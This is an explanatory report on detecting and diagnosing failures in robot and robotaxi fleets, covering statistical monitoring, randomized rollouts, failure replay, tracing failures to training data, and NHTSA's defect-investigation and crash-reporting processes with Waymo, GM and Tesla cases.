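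An operator could estimate how much of the failure rate comes from shared weaknesses. For each failure, it would find other robots on the same release that passed the same place on the same day, and calculate what percentage of them also failed. Suppose the fleet's overall failure rate is 1%. If about 1% of these robots failed, the errors are close to independent, but if 40% failed, a blind spot or a local condition is probably responsible. This method is a proposal, and it needs places that many robots pass, so it would be of little use for a household robot that is the only one to enter a particular kitchen.

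### Counting causes instead of failures

An operator can group failures that share a cause and chart the number of groups. The San Francisco stoppage would then count as one power cut instead of 1,593 stops. Removing duplicate reports isn't enough, because separate incidents can share a cause. The city's count of 42 incidents already combined repeated calls about the same incident, but most of the 42 probably resulted from the same power cut.

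The closed-lane incidents behind one of Waymo's November recalls may also need to be grouped by cause. Waymo linked its freeway stoppage to construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). If the three incidents on November 9 happened at the same roadworks, a chart of causes should count them as one occurrence.

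A count of causes does not measure severity, so the operator also needs a chart of how many robots each cause affected. Engineers should set the rule for grouping failures in advance, for example by combining those within an hour and 500 metres of each other, because anyone who groups failures after seeing the chart can make an alarm disappear. Even a good rule will miss some failures that share a cause. For example, if a policy misreads one type of temporary sign, the failures may occur months apart and in different cities.

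### Comparing robots in the same place and week

An operator can keep weather and traffic from distorting a comparison of two releases by comparing them only within the same city and week, a method statisticians call blocking.

When failures cluster, it is safer to compare two releases by counting the city-weeks in which each has the higher failure rate than by comparing total failures. Suppose the new release has the higher rate in nine out of ten city-weeks. If the releases were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. One storm with 200 failures could dominate a comparison of totals, but it can change only one of the ten results.

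Blocking shows only which release is worse, and both could be unacceptable. It also requires the two releases to run side by side, which is impossible if the whole fleet updates overnight. Robots on different releases still affect each other. If those on the new release often request help, those on the old one will also wait longer for it, and the comparison will understate the difference.

### Fixed reference scenarios

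Engineers can separate changes in the policy from changes in the world by testing every release on the same set of scenarios. If the policy acts partly at random, they have to run each scenario many times. They can also reweight the road data to a fixed mix of easy and hard sites. In the roadworks example, a mix of 90% easy sites and 10% hard ones gives both releases a failure rate of 0.19%, and the apparent tripling disappears. This reweighting gives the new release no credit for avoiding roadworks, so the operator should also report the number of failures.

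A fixed set of scenarios can't reveal a weakness that appears only in situations nobody thought to include. Engineers who keep improving the policy on the same scenarios may also improve its performance only there. Testing one car at a time would probably have missed San Francisco's main problem too. A simulated car could pass the test at every dark traffic light if a remote assistant always answered promptly. Engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars sharing one remote team to find the queue for help.

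### Discounted pooling across releases

Starting from zero with every release throws away a lot of data, while treating all releases as identical can hide a bad one. A compromise is to count the old release's data at a reduced weight w, between 0 and 1:

estimated rate = (new failures + w × old failures) / (new exposure + w × old exposure)

Suppose the old release had 12 failures in 10 million crossings, and the new one has had four in its first million.

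| Weight on old data | Estimated failures per million crossings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 4.0 |

With only four failures, some pooling makes the estimate steadier. But if the new release is worse, pooling pulls the estimate towards a record that no longer applies.

The weight matters even more over a series of releases. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots collects 3 million hours in each release. If the previous release counts at weight w, the one before it at w², and so on, the weighted total approaches 3 million / (1 − w). With w = 0.5, the total is 6 million hours, and a record with no injuries gives an upper bound of one injury in 2 million hours. With w = 0.9, the total is 30 million hours and the bound falls to one in 10 million. The higher weight lowers the bound without making the robots any safer, and the usual 95% guarantee no longer holds unless the releases have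 the same injury rate.

There are rarely enough failures to estimate w from the data, so the operator has to choose it by judgement, and should choose it before seeing the new release's results. A weight near 1 may be reasonable after a small map correction, but it should be much lower after retraining, especially for the behaviour that engineers were trying to change. The formula also treats every robot-hour as independent, but even 30 million pooled hours are poor evidence about power cuts if the fleet has been through only one.

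## Finding the cause of a cluster of failures

A control chart can show that failures have become more common, but not why. Suppose a warehouse operator's robots start dropping more parcels in the same month that the operator deployed a new release, fitted new grippers to some robots and opened two sites. Any of these changes could be responsible, or none of them. Engineers could work from the alarm to a cause in five steps:

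1. Group the failures that look alike.
2. Compare failure rates by release, hardware, site and situation.
3. List the possible causes and what each one predicts.
4. Reproduce the failure.
5. Change the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away.

The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

### Grouping similar failures

Engineers should group failures by what the robot did, such as closing its gripper too early. They should not group them by release or site, because those are the possible causes they want to compare. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) offers a scheme for robot arms that labels the type of failure, its outcome and whether the robot recovered. One group may still have several causes, as Waymo's school-bus incidents turned out to have two.

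In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), reviewers compare the expected result of each step with what the simulator recorded. If a robot misses a grasp but later picks up the object and then fails to place it, they blame the placement. As a check, three more reviewers labelled 30 of the failures without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Their majority label matched the original label for 27. Most of the disagreements were between similar errors, such as a bad placement and a bad grasp.

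A robot's visible failure may result from a mistake at an earlier step. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested AI agents that revise a robot's control program after each failure. In a tool-hanging task, one agent kept changing the final reaching movement, and the robot succeeded in only 7% of new trials. Agents that saw the result of each meaningful step, including perception, were better at finding the decision that caused the failure.

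### A new release at harder sites

Suppose the operator sends its new release mainly to difficult sites, because the managers there asked for it first.

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sites | 90 failures in 9 million tasks (10 per million) | 10 failures in 1 million tasks (10 per million) |
| Hard sites | 50 failures in 1 million tasks (50 per million) | 360 failures in 9 million tasks (40 per million) |
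| All sites | 140 failures in 10 million tasks (14 per million) | 370 failures in 10 million tasks (37 per million) |

The new release fails as often as the old one at easy sites and less often at hard ones, yet its overall failure rate is 2.6 times as high. The release and the difficulty of the work changed together, so the totals can't separate their effects, a problem statisticians call confounding.

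The opposite mistake, overlooking a bad release, is more dangerous. A cautious operator may deploy a release first at easy sites, where even a bad one can have a lower failure rate than the rest of the fleet.

Blocking, which here means comparing the two releases within each kind of site, solves the problem, but only because the operator knows which sites are hard and has both releases running at each kind of site.

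### Predictions that differ

A list of suspects is useful only if they predict different things. For the dropped parcels, the list might look like this:

| Suspected cause | What should happen if it is responsible |
|---|---|
| New release | At the same site, robots on the new release drop more parcels than robots on the old one. |
| New grippers | When technicians swap the grippers of two robots, the failures follow the gripper. |
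| Lighting at a new site | A robot from another site starts dropping parcels after it moves there. |
| A new kind of parcel | Robots drop it at every site, on both releases. |

Causes can also combine. If robots drop parcels only when they have both the new release and the new grippers, replacing either one would stop the failures. To detect this combination, the operator needs robots with all four pairings of old and new releases and grippers.

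### Staged rollout as an experiment

In a staged rollout, the operator deploys a release to part of the fleet before the rest. This limits the harm from a bad release, but it doesn't show whether the release caused a change in the failure rate. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) describe the same difficulty with Microsoft's software in *Safe Velocity*. The first people to get a new version are usually employees and volunteers, who are unlike most customers. Quality measures also vary so much over time that engineers can reliably detect only large changes, of perhaps 10% or more. Xia and colleagues therefore run a randomized experiment within each stage, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

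A robot operator could do this by giving the new release to a random half of the robots at each site, so that rain or a rush of awkward parcels affects both releases equally.

If the two releases are equally good, each failure is as likely to come from one half as from the other, even if the overall rate changes from hour to hour. The number of failures on the new release then behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If nine of ten failures are on the new release, that is fairly strong evidence against it, because at least nine heads in ten tosses occur only 1.1% of the time. If the split of work is uneven, the probability of "heads" is

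new exposure / (new exposure + old exposure)

Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, use this kind of test at Microsoft Azure to check whether an update makes rented cloud computers fail more often. Real failures often cluster, so the test's true false-alarm rate is not the nominal 5%. They show that assuming a different distribution for the case of no change only moves the alarm threshold and does not alter the trade-off between false alarms and missed problems. An operator could therefore keep the test and set its threshold from trial runs in which both halves have the same release.

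Random assignment removes confounding, but detecting a difference between releases still requires enough failures. The next table gives the time needed for an 80% chance of detecting a worse release, with half the robots on each release and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Fleet's failures before the update | If the new release triples the rate | If it doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a week | 23 weeks | 18 months |
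| 8 a day | A day and a half | 5 days |

In the smaller fleet, a four-week trial would have only an 8% chance of detecting a tripled failure rate. A CUSUM chart of the whole fleet would detect it in about seven weeks on average. The chart is faster because every robot runs the new release and the calculation treats the old rate as known. But the chart can't show whether a bad release or a wet month caused the increase.

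The operator also has to choose how many robots to put at risk. If 5% of the larger fleet gets the new release, detecting a tripled failure rate takes about a week. Detection is faster if half the fleet gets it, but a bad release then causes about twelve extra failures before it is detected, rather than about six.

Engineers who want to stop a bad trial early can use an e-process, which they can check after every failure. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, provide one that doesn't require a known baseline. For an even split, with a failures on the new release, b on the old one and n in total, a simple version of their measure of evidence is

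2^n × a! × b! / (n + 1)!

If the alarm is set at 20, which again limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, a trial in which every failure is on the new release would stop at the eighth failure. A coin-toss test that the engineers planned to run only once would need five failures. The continuous test needs more partly because it also tests for improvements.

Lindon and Malek also recommend checking whether each release's share of the records matches the share of robots assigned to it. If half the robots should have the new release but only 45% of the records come from them, some of those robots may be crashing before they can upload their logs. The worst failures would then be missing from the comparison.

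Some failures take time to develop. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) reports a trial in which a randomly chosen half of a company's devices received a new software version. More of these devices ran out of memory than those in the other half, a failure that happens only after a program has been running for a while. The statistical test detected the increase almost immediately. If robots were restarted every hour during a trial, such a fault might never appear.

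In a small fleet, a random split can easily put most of the heavily used robots in one half. Liu, Issa Mattos and colleagues (2021), in *Size matters?*, faced this problem when testing energy-management software on 28 employee cars. They repeated the random split hundreds of times and kept the split whose halves were most alike. This makes a test of energy use more precise, because every trip provides a measurement. It would not help much with a failure so rare that none of the 28 cars is likely to have it.

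### Replaying a failure

The simplest way to reproduce a failure is log replay, in which engineers feed the recorded sensor data to the policy again and check its output. This works until the policy chooses a different action from the one in the log. If a new release brakes a second earlier, for example, the next recorded image still comes from a car that hadn't yet braked.

To see what would have happened next, engineers have to rebuild the scene in a simulator, where the camera view changes with the robot's movements. They can then change one thing at a time, for example by giving a glossy parcel a matt surface. But if the simulator doesn't model reflections, the simulated robot may pick up both versions of the parcel. A driving simulator can also mislead engineers if its simulated drivers always make room for the robotaxi.

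If the robot succeeds when a failure is replayed in a simulator, that is only weak evidence against a suspected cause. If it fails, the failure may come from an error in the simulator. Simulating situations with a known real failure rate is a useful check. Tests with a physical robot in a workshop avoid some simulator errors, but a clean, quiet workshop may also lack whatever caused the problem.

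If the policy or the scene varies at random, engineers have to repeat the replay many times. When the failure recurs with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure recurs in 2% of replays, engineers need 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking a fix takes even more. By the rule of three, if the failure doesn't recur in 149 replays after the fix, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still about 2%. Showing that the fix has cut the rate to 0.2% takes about 1,500 replays without the failure.

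Starting the replay later can save time and help locate the mistake. Suppose replays fail 2% of the time when they start ten seconds before the drop, 3% when they start four seconds before, and 60% when they start three seconds before. The robot probably made the mistake, such as gripping the parcel in the wrong place, between four and three seconds before the drop.

Engineers can also change the policy's inputs. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) reruns a whole simulated task with one input, such as the wrist camera's image, replaced by an average image during one phase. Part of the analysis uses 32 pairs of runs per condition, with matching random seeds, so that any difference is less likely to be due to chance.

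Some driving models output a reason for each action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests these reasons by removing the named object from the camera images and running the model again. If the reason given for slowing down is a cyclist, and the car slows just as much with the cyclist removed, the cyclist probably wasn't the cause.

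### What the robot has to record

A replay can only be as faithful as the log. The log should contain at least the following:

| Record | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| Weights, settings, maps and sensor calibration | Two robots on the same release may have different settings. |
| Random seeds, or the random numbers themselves | With new random numbers, the robot may succeed. |
| Sensor data exactly as the policy received it, and any memory of earlier frames | Compressing the video can remove the detail that misled the policy. |
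| The time of each frame, decision and movement | A late frame changes what the policy reacts to. |
| Type of processor and version of the numerical software | Small rounding differences can grow into different movements. |
| Messages from remote staff and other robots | The cause may lie outside the robot. |

If the record is complete, replaying the log once should reproduce the same outputs. Engineers need many repetitions when part of the record is missing or when they want to know how often a changed policy would fail.

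Engineers also need a random sample of ordinary tasks to estimate how many glossy parcels the robots picked up safely. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which draws on interviews at several companies that test self-driving systems, recommends adding failures from the road to the tests that later releases have to pass.

### Tracing failures to training data

When a policy has learned by copying people, engineers can ask which demonstrations made a failure more likely. The direct method is to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy and test it again, but that is far too slow for thousands of demonstrations. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the answer with influence functions. For a single training step z and a single action a of the robot,

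influence of z on a = −∇log π(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) describes how the training error at step z changes with each weight, and H describes how sharply the total training error curves. The product −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) approximates how the finished weights would shift if z counted slightly more in training. The remaining factor, ∇log π(a), converts that shift into a change in the log probability of action a.

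The method then runs the robot, counts each successful run as +1 and each failed run as −1, and adds up a demonstration's influence on all the actions in those runs. A demonstration gets a low score if it mostly encouraged actions that ended in failure. Engineers remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrain.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest lifted it into position. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After they used the scores to choose the training data, the robot lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84 to 88% of 25 attempts.

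In another experiment, the robot had learned to pull a book out sideways whenever the background was white, even when another book lay on top of it. Removing the demonstrations that taught it to do this raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Methods for finding clumsy demonstrations failed in both experiments because the harmful demonstrations were smooth and successful.

Later results are less impressive. The table compares success rates before and after engineers removed the suspected demonstrations.

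| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CUPID, bin (Agia and colleagues) | 0% | 84 to 88% |
| CUPID, book (Agia and colleagues) | 44% | 84% |
| CUPID retested in *CuraEval*, square task | 80% | 82% |
| *ATHENA*, six tasks on a physical robot | 60% | 68% |
| Bedi's audit, best automatic method | 36% | 48% |

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested CUPID in *CuraEval*, using their own version of it on simulated tasks with demonstrations from people of varying skill. On the square task, the improvement of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. When they calculated the scores with three separately trained copies of the policy, the resulting rankings of the demonstrations agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.31. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also found that adding up influence as CUPID does gives unstable scores, and proposes using each step's largest influence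 instead. CUPID may have worked so much better in the bin and book experiments because each had one major weakness for it to find.

*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) cut the computing time from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26, which made the calculation practical for a policy with billions of weights. Using the scores to remove a third of the demonstrations raised the policy's success rate from 60% to 68%. Each rate comes from 150 trials, and a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time if the two policies were equally good. Removing a third at random lowered the success rate to 50%, so the scores helped choose which data to keep.

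Finding the bad demonstrations may not be enough to restore a policy's performance. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) made a simulated robot arm drop the object halfway through 40% of its demonstrations. Bedi tested simpler scores rather than influence functions. The best score separated good demonstrations from bad ones fairly well, but curating the demonstrations with it recovered less than half of the lost performance. A policy trained only on clean demonstrations still failed more than a third of the time.

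Retraining can also change a policy's behaviour by chance, so engineers should compare the retrained policy with policies trained after removing the same amount of data at random. None of these experiments involved a fleet in service. A robotaxi company might have only a dozen recordings of a rare failure, and some of its training may use rewards instead of demonstrations.

### Tracing failures to parts of the system

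Engineers can also look for the part of the policy responsible for the failures. The internal features that Ahmed and colleagues use to detect failures can also help explain them. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have located the bowl incorrectly, or located it correctly but closed the gripper too early. The second explanation is more likely if a "gripper closing next" feature is active and a "gripper near bowl" feature is not.

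To test whether the policy acts on a feature, Ahmed and colleagues force the feature to stay on while the robot works. In one policy, this made the arm move in the predicted direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. This shows that these features can control the arm, but not that they caused any particular failure. Ahmed and colleagues don't offer a way to repair the policy.

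Repair is easier when the system has separate parts. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) divides a robot's work between a grasping module and a planning module, and automatically decides which one caused each failure. Its decisions matched a human audit for 49 of 58 failures on a physical robot. Grasping failures fell from 161 in 250 attempts with the original policy to 19 with the new system. The new system also differed in other ways, so the improvement doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributed.

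### What counts as a root cause

In the recycling-bin experiment, the code was correct and every demonstration had succeeded. If the same failure happened in a fleet, engineers could reasonably name four different root causes.

Engineers could blame missing data, because the policy had seen too few bins that it needed to lift. This explanation suits a policy that learns from examples, and the obvious remedy is to add more such examples. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gives a similar explanation for robots that ignore instructions. Their training data may vary so little in wording that they learn to act on the scene alone. But engineers can blame missing data for any failure, since no data set contains everything. To test the explanation, they can add examples of the missing kind and compare the result with adding the same number of ordinary examples.

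The training objective is another possible cause. Imitation learning rewards a policy for matching the demonstrator's movements, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. An error in one situation in a million barely affects the average loss, so more data in the same proportions may not help. Waymo admitted that its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which also sounds more like a problem of priorities than of missing examples. But changing the objective can alter the policy's behaviour everywhere, so a failure that disappears afterwards may have had some other cause.

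A manager might instead blame the release process, because somebody approved the policy without testing it on unevenly loaded bins, and the same process could let the next weakness through. This explanation is the most useful for preventing different failures in future, but it doesn't help engineers repair the current policy. It also isn't specific to this defect, since tests miss every defect that reaches customers.

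Finally, the operator could conclude that the cause was the operating domain, because the policy worked with the bins it was trained on and should not have been used with others. This is often the quickest cause to remove. Waymo, for example, imposed restrictions on the day of the San Antonio flood. But an operator can't exclude every difficult situation.

All four answers can be true at once, because changing any one of these things might have prevented the failure. A root-cause report is therefore more useful if it includes the change that removed the failure and the comparison that ruled out chance. For example, "Training on 500 more heavy bins cut failures from 40% to 3%, while 500 more ordinary bins made no difference" is more informative than "insufficient training data". The operator can then record the gap in its release tests as a separate cause, with its own remedy.

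## Defect investigations and the data they rest on

An operator can check its own logs to find out why its robots are failing, but a government investigator has to start with what other people send in. In the US, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) does this work for vehicles. Its main sources of data date from a time when every car had a human driver, and usually an owner who could complain about defects. A robotaxi has no driver, and its owner may be the company under investigation.

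### From complaint to recall

ODI routinely receives two kinds of data: complaints from the public and early-warning reports that manufacturers must file every quarter under a law Congress passed in 2000. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) explains who must report what. A company that makes or sells at least 5,000 light vehicles a year must report claims of death or injury and send copies of many field reports, in which its staff describe failures. It must also send counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims for each model, going back ten model years. Smaller vehicle makers and most equipment makers report only deaths.

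ODI screeners look through this material for patterns and propose investigations. Each stage below includes a case that NHTSA opened in October or November 2026.

| Stage | What ODI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | Decides whether to grant an outsider's request for an investigation | Breathalyser ignition locks that allegedly distract drivers |
| Preliminary evaluation | Assesses how widespread and serious an alleged defect is | Chest clips on child seats that broke into small pieces (5 reports) |
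| Engineering analysis | Studies the problem, its scope and its severity in more depth | Honda engines that fail to restart after stopping automatically (701 complaints) |
| Recall query | Checks whether an earlier recall had the right scope and an adequate remedy | Ford rear-view cameras that still freeze after a software update (5 complaints) |

If ODI concludes from an engineering analysis that there is a safety defect, it can send the manufacturer a recall request. Most manufacturers agree to a recall before this point. If a manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can hold a public meeting, order a recall and defend the order in court, as it did with GM's wheels.

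No fixed number of complaints starts an investigation. Five reports were enough for the child seats, probably because at least one child had put a broken piece in their mouth. NHTSA's lawyers say that to force a recall, the agency must show that the problem is severe, and must also show either that it is frequent or what causes it. This roughly follows the legal test from *Wheels*.

### The 2015 audit

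When GM began recalling millions of cars for a faulty ignition switch in 2014, ODI had already been receiving reports of the problem for more than ten years. The Secretary of Transportation asked the department's inspector general, an independent auditor, to find out why nobody had acted on them. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes problems at every step leading up to an investigation.

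The first problem was how manufacturers sorted their reports. They had 24 codes to choose from, while an average car may have over 15,000 components. ODI staff said a company could file a faulty air-bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or the electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, ODI let them decide. Some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases like "strange odor" instead. NHTSA had the power to inspect their records but had never used it, and ODI's director told the auditors that the office relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death or injury. ODI had asked it about inconsistencies by early 2012, but took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014.

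Complaints had the opposite problem. ODI received too many to read properly, nearly 78,000 in 2014, or about 330 per working day. One employee did the first screening and spent roughly half of each day on other work, which left about 45 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. The screener passed about 10% to eight specialists and set the rest aside. The screener estimated that 50 to 75% of complaints named the wrong part of the car.

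The third problem was statistical. ODI ran five tests on the early-warning data:

- **Crow-AMSAA** looked for trends in the counts.
- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how unusual a combination of counts is, allowing for counts that normally rise and fall together.
- **The "probability measure"** was another test on the counts.
- **Logistic regression** analysed the counts of deaths and injuries.
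- **CRM-114**, a text filter, picked out field reports for staff to read.

Academic statisticians who advised the auditors thought using several tests was sound. However, ODI had no reliable baseline, because it had not consistently worked out what the test results would look like if no vehicle had a defect. It therefore could not tell how many false flags to expect. Suppose ODI tracks 200 models over ten model years under 24 codes, which makes 48,000 series of counts. (These numbers, apart from the 24 codes, are invented.) If a series with no defect has a one-in-1,000 chance of a high score each quarter, ODI should expect 48 false flags a quarter. If the chance is one in 100, it should expect 480, far too many for the four people who handled early-warning data.

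ODI also had not regularly checked whether the tests worked. It had evaluated only one of the tests for counts on held-out data, and only when that test was new. The developer of another test said that it should give the same result every time it is run on the same data in the same order. ODI staff said the results varied, and their managers had not considered this a problem.

ODI could reject even a good proposal. In 2013 screeners proposed 56 investigations of cars and other light vehicles. ODI turned down 32 and recorded no reason for 18 of those decisions. Officials preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of investigations in 2011 and 2012 did. A share that high may mean that ODI was declining weaker cases that involved real defects. Some screeners had stopped proposing investigations into the kinds of problems ODI had rejected before.

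### Eleven years of reports on an ignition switch

GM's ignition switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" if the driver's knee bumped the keys. This shut off the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and kept the air bags from inflating in a crash. The defect therefore produced reports of cars that stalled and reports of air bags that did not deploy, but ODI staff did not connect the two.

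| Date | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion driver complains that the engine shut off three times when a knee hit the keys. | ODI's contractors file it under "headlights" and "unknown". |
| March 2005 | A GM employee reports the same problem in a Chevrolet Cobalt. | GM files it under "engine". |
| February 2007 | A GM service bulletin describes keys that turn by accident. | GM files it under "steering". |
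| June 2007 | GM sends a state trooper's report on a fatal crash, which links the switch to the air bags. | Two ODI employees review the file, but neither notes the link. |
| November 2007 | A screener has proposed investigating air-bag failures, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. | A panel declines and does not record why. |
| 2010 | New complaints arrive. | A screener drops the matter because the complaint rate is falling. |
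| 2012 to 2013 | GM sends 13 field reports on air bags that may involve the switch. | ODI reads one before the recall. |
| February 2014 | GM notifies NHTSA of a recall. | |

Staff overlooked most of those 13 reports because GM had started sending Word files in the newer .docx format, which the text filter could not read. Nobody noticed this until after the recall. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the US, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

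The panel's decision in 2007 rested partly on an air-bag investigator's finding that complaints about air bags were about as common for the Cobalt and Ion as for similar cars. That comparison pooled every reason why an air bag might not inflate. As an invented example, suppose the Cobalt has 12 such failures per million and similar cars have 10, which looks ordinary. If five of the Cobalt's 12 happened with the switch in "accessory", against 0.1 per million in similar cars, the Cobalt's rate for that kind of failure is 50 times higher. The crash recorders could show the position of the switch, so investigators could have made this comparison for cars with usable recordings.

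A learned policy would be even harder to sort by component. Light-vehicle makers now have 25 codes, including forward collision avoidance and lane departure prevention, but none for automated driving as a whole. A car that detects a flood and drives into it has working brakes, steering and sensors. Its maker could reasonably choose "vehicle speed control", "forward collision avoidance" or no code at all.

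### Later audits and reforms

By November 2016 NHTSA had completed 12 of the auditors' 17 recommendations, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016). It had given manufacturers a template for field reports and let the public attach documents to complaints. Screeners had a matrix that combined a problem's frequency and danger. Investigators had six weeks to decide whether to open a case, and any problem they had not decided on by then went automatically to the next panel meeting.

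The missing baseline was harder to fix. The auditors had asked NHTSA to work out which test scores were statistically significant. NHTSA concluded that its early-warning data could not support criteria for statistical significance, and hired outside experts to review its methods. NHTSA's conclusion may well be right, because if companies sort the same failure differently, a jump in one company's count may only mean that an employee has started using a different code.

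In its 2023 report to Congress, NHTSA judged that counts of complaints and field reports were the least effective part of the system, though manufacturers put a lot of work into them. It found copies of individual reports much more useful. NHTSA listed 24 possible improvements, most aimed at getting more detail on each incident sooner, and planned to propose them as new rules. One would specify how manufacturers report over-the-air updates to cars. For a fleet that runs a learned policy, such reports could help investigators match failures to releases.

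An audit published the same month by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2023) found that ODI had reorganised, modernised its data systems and improved how it ranked risks, but had missed its own deadlines for all five types of investigation that the auditors examined. Slow investigations matter more for software because, if a company deploys a new release every month, a year-long investigation may end with findings about a policy that no car still runs.

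### Crash reports from driverless cars

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo filed a crash report five days later, and ODI opened an evaluation the same day. NHTSA (2026) lists that report as the evaluation's only source, and ODI had no owner complaints or early-warning reports.

Waymo had to file that report under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. It probably doesn't have to file full early-warning reports, because its whole fleet in November was smaller than the threshold of 5,000 vehicles a year. The threshold is based on the number of vehicles rather than the miles they drive, although a robotaxi drives more than a private car.

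NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules. They took effect on June 16, 2025, and run until April 2028. A named company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets one of these conditions:

| Result of the crash | Driverless system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
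| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, if the car hit a vehicle or object or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

The reporting deadlines start when the company learns of the crash. The company must also report crashes that its car allegedly contributed to without touching anything, for instance by braking suddenly in front of another driver. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day per violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

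These reports reach NHTSA much faster than quarterly counts, and each describes a single event. But they are poorly suited to control charts because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Anyone can calculate Waymo's crash rates because the company voluntarily publishes its mileage.

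Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the description of what happened. NHTSA's staff can still read them, but outside analysts need the version to compare releases and the description to group similar failures.

The largest gap is that companies only have to report crashes. A robotaxi can speed past a school, drive into a closed lane or block an ambulance without triggering a report. The 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's power cut did not have to be reported either. NHTSA can investigate such behaviour, and it says in the order that it will consider incidents without a crash, but it has to learn about them some other way.

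On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos on social media. NHTSA (2026) opened a review of the petition in October, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. Videos like these can show that a car broke the law, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people don't post the many times a robotaxi drives past a school at a legal speed.

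Only the operator can easily supply that rate. NHTSA can compel it to hand over logs, but somebody still has to search them. If a company reports 20 cases of speeding, these may be all there were or only the ones its detector caught. Investigators should therefore ask, for each release, how the company searched, how many miles or school zones the search covered, and how many known cases it missed. These are proposals based on the problems with failure detectors, and the order requires none of this information.

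Federal officials have started to pay attention to problems other than crashes. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation urged developers to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. One of the planned rules begins with a request for public comment on how to assess driverless systems, so binding tests probably won't come soon.

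### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) presents investigators with different problems from Waymo's fleet, which is small and has every car under the company's control. ODI's investigation of FSD in poor visibility covers about 3.2 million cars, most of them privately owned.

Owners of cars with FSD can file complaints, but they did not do so for this problem, perhaps because drivers who crash in sun glare blame the glare rather than the software. Of the nine crashes that NHTSA lists as the basis for its engineering analysis, it learned of two from the manufacturer and seven from Standing General Order reports or the press.

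Owners did complain about mistakes they could see. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas over reports that the cars broke traffic laws with FSD on (Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2025). The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light. Other drivers complained that FSD misread traffic lights or did not stop fully at red ones.

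Crash reports also leave out failures that drivers correct. If FSD misses a red light and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report. The crash count therefore depends on both the policy and the drivers' attention. The count could rise after an update that improved FSD, if drivers came to trust the system more and watched the road less.

In the visibility case, ODI is examining whether FSD can detect when its cameras have poor visibility and warn the driver early enough. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that Tesla's update for the problem might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that NHTSA was also looking at six more crashes that might be related. NHTSA (2026) sent Tesla a further request for information in July. Electrek's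 *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* counts this case among three federal investigations into FSD under way in March and says that an engineering analysis is the step that typically precedes a recall.

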